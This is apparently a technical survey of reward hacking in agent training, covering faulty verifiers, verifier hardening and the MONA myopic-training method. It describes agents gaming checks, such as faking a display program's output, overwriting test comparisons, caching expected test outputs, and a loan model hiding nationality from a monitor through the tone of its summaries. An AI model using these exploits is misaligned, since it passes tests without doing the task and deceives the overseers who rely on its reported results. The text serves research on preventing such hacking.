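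The optimiser matters as well. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the run with 15% noise collapsed to a true reward of 0.083 under an earlier training recipe, which had a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of updates. One run with the exact reward also collapsed under that recipe, to 0.401, so noise wasn't the only problem.

The Python and arithmetic experiments use outcome checks. The same mechanism should apply to step verifiers, because an agent can learn to trigger their repeatable errors too. The error rates don't carry over directly, though. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false acceptance, a 20-step trajectory has a 64% chance of at least one.

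### What training records cannot reveal

A rising reward may come from more correct answers, more wrong answers that the verifier accepts, or both. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of all answers, and a share $q$ of those accepted are wrong, then the share of all answers that are correct is $p(1-q)$.

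If $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward goes up but correct answers fall from 48% to 42%. With dots for rates of change, correctness is falling whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left side is the loss from the growing share of errors, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance.

Moya and colleagues also derive when $q$ grows. Let $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ be the directions in which changing the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. In an idealised version of training with very small steps, $q$ grows exactly when

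$$(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + q\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it increases with $q$, so accepted errors can contribute to their own spread. While they are still very rare, the first term determines whether they spread, and they do so only if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. This fits the finding by Egashira and colleagues that rare patterns associated with wrong answers usually faded.

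A developer may be unable to detect from the training logs alone that a verifier is accepting wrong answers. Suppose that every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in another. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, the logs contain the same rewards, gradients and probabilities, so no monitor that uses only those logs can distinguish the cases, however much data it has.

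The argument applies only when the monitor has no other information about correctness. A programmer who reads a patch and recognises a special case for one test adds such information. A second automatic verifier helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Choudhury trained several PRMs on the same kind of attempts, and their errors were not independent.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers for true correctness and using the labels to correct the training update. They prove that the correction can reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's opposing effect. Partial auditing did both in experiments on simple decision problems and with a language model. These results concern whole answers. For an agent's steps, auditors would also need to judge whether an action was useful when the agent took it.

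### A bound on the gap

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, give an upper limit on the difference between measured and true reward. Let $V(x)$ be the probability of outcome $x$ according to the verifier and $V^*(x)$ its true probability. If the reward $R(x)$ always lies between $-C$ and $C$, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_V[R] - \mathbb{E}_{V^*}[R]\big| = \Big|\sum_x \big(V(x)-V^*(x)\big)R(x)\Big| \le C\sum_x |V(x)-V^*(x)|.$$

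The last sum is twice the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V\|V^*)/2}$. If the KL divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, the difference in reward is therefore at most

$$2C\sqrt{\varepsilon/2} = C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 94% of attempts when only 67% truly succeed. The divergence is about 0.22 nats, so with $C = 1$ the limit on the difference between the two rates is 0.66. For rewards between 0 and 1, subtracting 0.5 from every reward leaves the difference unchanged and reduces $C$ to 0.5, which halves the limit to 0.33. The actual difference is 0.27.

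The bound applies to the distributions the agent produces after training, so measuring $\varepsilon$ on the starting model isn't enough. If the agent learns a trick that always passes the verifier but never works, the verifier assigns success a probability of 1 when the true probability is 0. The divergence is then infinite and the bound gives no protection. Estimating $\varepsilon$ also requires the true outcomes, which developers lack.

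A gap in average reward doesn't determine damage either. The verifier with a missing rule had a large gap but did almost no harm, because its rankings were mostly right. When the reward is summed over steps, the limit also grows with the number of steps, since the total can reach the number of steps times the largest single-step reward.

### Two verifiers with different blind spots

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, tests agents on a simulated smartphone with apps for email, calendars and shopping. Its verifier compares every action that changes the phone's state with a list of reference actions written by people. Fixed values such as identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges flexible text such as the wording of a message.

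They compared this verifier with a language-model judge alone on 450 attempts that people had labelled.

| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Checks on each action | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Only about half the attempts that the judge accepted were successful. Dividing recall by precision shows that it accepted about 57% more attempts than actually succeeded. The action-level verifier accepted about 4% fewer than actually succeeded.

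Flexible text remains the weak point, since an agent could, for example, fill a message with code-like text that overwhelms the judge and hides that content is missing. Froger and colleagues include anti-hacking checks here, but their comparison measures accuracy on existing attempts, so it doesn't show how well the checks work when an agent trains against them. The verdict covers a whole attempt but depends on checks of individual actions, so this case is more relevant to step rewards than an ordinary final-answer check is.

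A verifier can also fail without any confusing text. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and asked for a rule that explains the direction. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed each train's direction, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether the answer gave each train the right label.

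Helff and colleagues exposed this shortcut by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. GPT-5 and Olmo3 models, whose training included reinforcement learning on automatic checks, used the shortcut, while models without that training never did. Across all models, the shortcut was used 458 times in the ten harder levels and 40 times in the ten easier ones. GPT-5-mini never used it at its lowest reasoning setting, but used it 32 times at the medium setting and 84 times at the highest.

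These model families differ in many ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that training caused the shortcuts. A controlled experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a model, using a different verifier for each but keeping everything else the same. The gap between the two checks began to grow midway through training with the original verifier, but the gap stayed near zero when the renaming check was the reward.

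Some answers phrased the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has car 0 or car 10. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to hide their shortcuts, but the model may simply have been following the instruction to write a rule.

The renaming test checks outcomes, but it could also work for some steps. If a bug-fixing agent earns a step reward when its edit passes visible tests, developers could change the tests' inputs without changing the required behaviour. An edit written only for the original inputs would then fail.

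### Choosing a verifier

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* recommends auditing a verifier's selection error before training on it. Outside the paper's artificial setting, this requires examples whose true quality someone can judge. For instance, experts could rank a few hundred pairs of steps, including padded, incomplete and irrelevant ones. The audit also worked on 14 real access-control policies, where the outcome-only verifier again ranked explanations no better than chance. But that task was too easy for training to usefully test the predictions.

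An audit can find only the errors that its examples contain. For instance, one PRM looked robust to edited solutions but gave full marks to an empty opening sentence. Developers therefore need to collect new audit examples from the policy as it changes.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* recommends erring towards pessimism. The arithmetic experiments support this, since false rejections mostly delayed learning while false acceptances stopped or reversed it. But a pessimistic verifier can still do harm. In the original experiments, a pessimistic verifier with 30% noise did damage of 0.230. The policy also learns nothing about a type of task if the verifier rejects every attempt at it. The paper cites Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who found random false rejections more damaging than random false acceptances on grade-school mathematics. Pessimism seems most useful when the alternative is a false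 acceptance that the policy can trigger repeatedly.

Adding a precision term to a coverage-based reward removes the direct incentive to pad. In one run with the exact reward, which includes a precision term, the number of cited features fell from 5.3 to 3.9. Adding one also worked for Dariani and colleagues' tool calls. The term is less effective when most available features are relevant. On five of the real access-control policies, the model trained to pad had the highest combined score of six models, 0.779, because citing nearly everything lowered its precision only slightly. The differences in combined score were within the margin of error, but the model's padding was clear from its recall of 0.965, though not from its combined score.

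Occasionally using an accurate checker can also help. When Egashira and colleagues substituted the true checker on every tenth training step, the runs that had stalled mostly recovered. The run that had collapsed needed the true checker on every second step. In most cases the models kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty checker but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted everything and so provided no training signal, which meant the models learned only from the true checker.

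### Hardening with weaker models

Developers can also search for a verifier's flaws and repair them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automate this for outcome checks on command-line tasks in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. When they told three leading models to cheat, the models found exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks. In one task, an agent had to configure a virtual display with three screen resolutions. It replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

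The method first moves the verifier to a separate workspace and copies over only the files needed for grading, so the agent can't edit the tests. A language model that can see the verifier's code then looks for a way to pass without doing the task. Another model call proposes a repair. The system accepts the repair only if it passes review, known legitimate solutions still pass the verifier, and a new attempt can solve the task honestly. The search then starts again on the repaired verifier.

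GPT-5.6-Luna hardened 102 tasks from Terminal Bench. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then solved them honestly or cheated successfully when told to.

| Verifier | Honest success | Cheating, no hints | Cheating, known exploits supplied | Cheating, verifier's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
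| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separating the workspace stopped most known exploits but did little against attackers who could read the verifier's code. Repairing the verifier repeatedly helped more against these attackers. In one software task, the attacking model disabled the library function that compared results. The system replaced that function, the attacker overwrote the replacement, and the next repair moved the comparison into the test itself. When the system instead collected up to 15 attacks and made a single repair, attackers who could read the code still had a success rate of 83.3%.

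The acceptance checks matter because a verifier can resist cheating by rejecting honest work. Without those checks, cheating with the code visible fell further, to 57.5%, but honest success also fell, to 71.2%.

Zeng and colleagues haven't yet trained an agent on the hardened verifiers. An agent in training normally can't read the verifier's code, so its initial chance of finding an exploit may be closer to the 12.1%. But it makes thousands of attempts and is rewarded for each exploit that works, and the 63.1% shows that many flaws remain for it to find. Hardening step verifiers would also require examples of legitimate intermediate steps, which are harder to collect than complete solutions because an honest agent can reach the same result in many ways.

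## Training the agent on one step's reward at a time

Repairing a verifier removes known exploits. Developers can also reduce what an agent gains from unknown ones by changing how training uses the scores. To do this, they have to separate the choice of what to score a step on, such as a reviewer's opinion or a test result, from the choice of *reward horizon*, which is how many later rewards count towards the step's credit. A one-step horizon counts only the step's own reward, while a full horizon also counts every later reward in the attempt.

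Whether a method scores every step is largely independent of how far ahead it looks when crediting a step. Many methods that score every step still use a full horizon, crediting each step with later rewards as well as its own. The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* is one example. VPR, which scores puzzle moves with a solver, credits each move only with its own score.

### How an early step sets up a later exploit

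Suppose a reviewer scores each of the bug-fixing agent's steps from 0 to 1, and the agent earns a further 1 when all the visible tests pass. At step 4, the agent saves the expected output of every visible test to a file, which looks like ordinary record-keeping. At step 12, it changes the faulty function to look for an answer in that file before computing one, which looks like routine caching. The visible tests then pass because the function returns the saved answers, but the bug is still there.

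At step 4 the agent could have reproduced the bug instead. The table compares the two options, ignoring discounting and the reviewer's other scores.

| Step 4 | Reviewer's score | Chance that the tests pass later | Score plus expected later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | 0.6 | 50% | 1.1 |
| Save the expected outputs | 0.5 | 100% | 1.5 |

Training over the full horizon favours saving the file, while training on one step at a time favours reproducing the bug. One-step training works even if the reviewer suspects nothing, as long as they slightly prefer the honest step.

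*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking*. An undesired strategy gets high total reward only if the agent takes at least two necessary steps, none of which is sufficient alone. Here, creating the file brings no reward until the function reads it, and the function can't read a file that doesn't exist.

### The two objectives

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, a training method from Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ is the one that maximises

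$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA replaces this with

$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t).$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward from the environment. The second, $r^A$, is *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Without approval, the bug-fixing agent would have no reason to read a file or reproduce a bug, because neither makes a test pass straight away. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), in *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, describe the agent's foresight as coming from the reward instead of the optimisation.

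The method needs no new training algorithm. Developers can split each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, add the approval to each episode's reward, and train on the episodes as usual. *MONA Three Month Later* (2025) points out that chatbot training from human ratings is already similar, because people typically rate one reply at a time.

### Experiments with the same rewards and different horizons

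Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they built to study multi-step hacking. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same rewards and only the horizon differed.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge model rewarded valid, correct tests regardless of how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained over the full horizon was often writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs per method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on high-quality held-out tests.

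In the second environment, the model first had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

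MONA reached about that level. The full-horizon model scored well above it and almost never triggered the monitor. That model had learned to describe the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English, and then to act on the tone of its own summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the full-horizon model's performance fell sharply and MONA's stayed the same.

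The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality at all.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original paper's released data, that agents used this hack in 91.5% of attempts after ordinary training and in none after MONA training. When MONA was applied to a policy that already hacked every time, the policy unlearned the hack and learned to push in a single box.

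Since only the horizon differed, these experiments are good evidence that a full horizon can cause this kind of hacking, but weaker evidence about real agents, because both language-model tasks have only two steps and the researchers designed them to invite hacking. In early versions of the test-writing task, the model rarely tried to hack, and both methods learned safe behaviour. The team also built an auction game in which they expected agents with a full horizon to collude. The agents never settled on collusion, so the team couldn't test whether MONA prevents it.

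### Why the scheme stops paying

MONA leaves later rewards out of the credit for each step, so a later payoff can't make training favour that step. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this with a causal diagram. Ordinary training gives an agent choosing an action an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current reward, the current approval and the state that determines them.

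The argument also requires that the approval not depend on what actually happened next, because otherwise the approval would reward the agent for the later payoff. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result as the approval for the summary. The hack returned even though the horizon was still one step, because the trained model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy.

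This condition excludes many of the step scores developers use for agents, including rollout labels and the PRMs trained on them. If the agent saves the expected outputs and every continuation from there passes the tests, the step gets the highest label. Training on that label favours the exploit even with a horizon of one step. Retraining a PRM on the outcomes of new attempts, as Choudhury did, can have the same effect more slowly, because a set-up step that led to success in one round scores higher in the next.

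MONA is based on the assumption that people can judge a single step more reliably than a long plan, and that a single bad step does less damage than a bad plan. This is plausible when steps are small, but developers have to choose the size. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. If one step of the bug-fixing agent covered everything from the first edit to the final submission, the agent could carry out the whole caching scheme within that step.

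If these conditions hold, the agent gains nothing from a multi-step scheme unless the overseer approves of each part on its merits. The agent can still exploit a flaw in how a single step is scored. In the test-writing environment, the researchers sometimes saw programs that checked for each test input and returned the expected output. Their penalty for long programs removed the benefit of doing this, but MONA did nothing to prevent it. The agent also still benefits from making a step look more useful than it is.

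Multi-step hacks can still occur under MONA. If the reviewer happened to prefer saving the expected outputs, the agent would save them. At step 12 it could then earn the test reward within a single step by reading the saved file. An agent might also have picked up its own goals in training and plan towards them, even though the reward gives it no incentive to do so.

### The limit set by the overseer's foresight

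An overseer who can't see why a step is useful will give it a low score, and the agent will learn to avoid it. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Training that relied on human approval would probably never have produced it. MONA therefore keeps the agent from learning some good strategies along with the bad ones.

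Their first reply is that an agent trained this way can still surpass its overseer. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the reward that an expert with policy $\pi$ would expect to earn from state $s$ onwards, and set

$$r^A(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(s_{t+1})\big].$$

The agent then takes the action that would be best if the expert did the rest of the task. By a standard theorem, an agent that does this at every step earns at least as much reward as the expert. Suppose the expert fixes 60% of bugs when starting with the error log and 40% when starting with the documentation, and starts each way half the time, for 50% overall. The agent would always start with the log and fix at least 60%. If the approval instead equalled the value of the best possible policy, the agent would be optimal.

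In the theorem, "earns" refers to the measured reward. The theorem also assumes exact approval, so it doesn't cover an overseer who misjudges the odds. In practice the overseer has to predict how useful an action will be, which is easier than working out the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect prediction to be the right choice in many cases. A more cautious overseer would approve only steps that fit a plan they could finish themselves. A less cautious one could consult a prediction market, but the traders might notice that a summary hides the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

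Developers can also lengthen the horizon a little. In Camera Dropbox, an agent with inaccurate approval still learned the intended behaviour when a few later rewards counted, but it learned to hack when the horizon was longer. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, they could use a longer horizon without the agent learning to hack. Developers of a real agent don't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit needs, so they would have to guess and err towards a short horizon.

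In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because people could still detect and patch most reward hacking. That reason has become weaker. For example, Helff and colleagues found GPT-5 models exploiting a verifier without being told to cheat. But the models' shortcut fits in a single answer, so a shorter horizon wouldn't have removed it.

In the comments on *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a reader objected that a computer-using agent would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. Rohin Shah, one of MONA's developers, doubted that a weak agent would hack a judge. He argued that if an overseer of a restaurant booking wrongly approves a click on "Menu", the overseer will approve going back next, so the agent is inefficient but not useless. He also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action.

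This reply is convincing when the judge is an attentive person, whose mistakes vary, but less so when it is a trained model, which repeats its mistakes. The small policy trained by Tiwari and colleagues was far too weak to plan a deception, yet it found an empty sentence that its PRM scored perfectly.

In Camera Dropbox, Heath made a first attempt to replace exact approval with a learned model. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour and another the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two.

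| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from one run of 1,536 training steps, while the original runs had about a million. An agent that fails most of its attempts has little chance to hack, so the zero is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, as Heath acknowledges. The second classifier also needs labelled examples of hacking, but MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody can recognise the hack.

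### The older case for supervising process

The idea behind MONA is older than the name. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) for building AI systems from steps that people understand and training each step on how well it does its own job. They said such systems could help with tasks whose outcomes take decades to appear, such as long-range forecasts, and would be safe "by construction" because there would be no outcome measure to game. Steven Byrnes later discussed a version of the idea in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which traces it mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Shah confirmed that the version Byrnes discussed is the same idea as MONA.

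Ought also expected developers to feel constant pressure to train the whole system on final results, because this nearly always improves whichever metric they track. A commenter doubted that anyone running such a system would resist that pressure.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the related safety argument that people can easily discard a solution with a wrong answer, but find it much harder to catch wrong reasoning behind a right answer. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems and had people check the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each version of the model.

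| Training | Reward model used to choose answers | Correct answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Trained on outcomes | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | Trained on outcomes | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions, then PRM scores | Trained on step labels | 3.8% |

Some human guidance on reasoning seems to have helped, but the step labels did no better than the worked solutions alone. The estimates are also rough, since the 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if both raters have to agree on an error and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

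When Uesato and colleagues trained on PRM scores, they treated each step as its own episode, which gave training a one-step horizon. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and the method kept the one with the highest score. Later work often kept the step scores but dropped the one-step horizon. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this change rewards an agent for a process that both looks good and leads to a high outcome reward, which can make a bad process harder to detect.

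Lightman and colleagues make the safety claim that step supervision rewards reasoning humans endorse, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* makes the same claim. When a learned PRM replaces the human judge, this claim holds only as far as the PRM is accurate on the policy's current output.

Ought's claim that there is no outcome measure to game holds only if nobody trains the scorer on outcomes. Even then, the agent can game the step-level reward instead. Ought's claim about long-term tasks holds in a weaker form. Developers can still train the agent without waiting for results, but they then have no results that could reveal a bad scorer.

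The incentive argument is the strongest. If the horizon is one step and the scores don't depend on outcomes, a later payoff can't reinforce the earlier step that set it up, even if the scorer is inaccurate. An inaccurate scorer can still train the agent to take bad steps, but each one is reinforced only by its own score.

### What outcome-only training does to single steps

Developers could avoid faulty step scores by training only on outcomes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that this can make an agent's steps worse on average. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on DeepCoder-MT, a set of programming tasks that allow up to ten turns. They also scored the code at each turn by the share of unit tests it passed, but did not use that score in training. During training, the trajectory reward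 rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097.

To compare decisions directly, the team put the original and trained models in the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each. They used the programming tasks and FrozenLake, a grid game where a program can compute the exact value of every move. They then repeated the test after inserting a mistake at the previous step.

| Share of situations where the trained model acted better | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
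|---|---|---|
| All situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Just after a mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |

Training mainly made the model better at recovering from errors. When both models continued from the same mistake, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks and the original completed 22.9%.

A lower step score doesn't always mean a worse decision. When the score is based on passing tests, a rough first program may score poorly but still show the agent where the difficulty lies. This explanation works less well for FrozenLake, because the score there is the value of a move under the best possible continuation.

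The loss matters most when an agent has few turns or can't undo its mistakes. With the full number of turns, the trained model solved 59.0% of the programming tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for the original. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 29.2%, fewer than the original's 34.0%.

Accurate step rewards can help with this. On FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value made performance much steadier when turns were limited. Developers rarely have that value, which is the ideal approval in Farquhar and colleagues' theorem. On a set of tool-calling tasks with no exact step values, two methods that give denser credit did about as well as outcome-only GRPO.

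Zhu and colleagues therefore propose *BudgetMix*, which keeps the outcome reward but varies the number of turns allowed during training. On the programming tasks, it raised the success rate from 29.2% to 38.1% with a quarter of the turns, and from 59.0% to 61.2% with all of them. The average step score stayed level or rose slightly. BudgetMix makes early mistakes more likely to lead to failure without needing a step scorer, but it still credits every step with the final result. A tight limit leaves less room for long schemes, but the bug-fixing agent can cheat in only two steps, by saving the expected outputs and reading them back.
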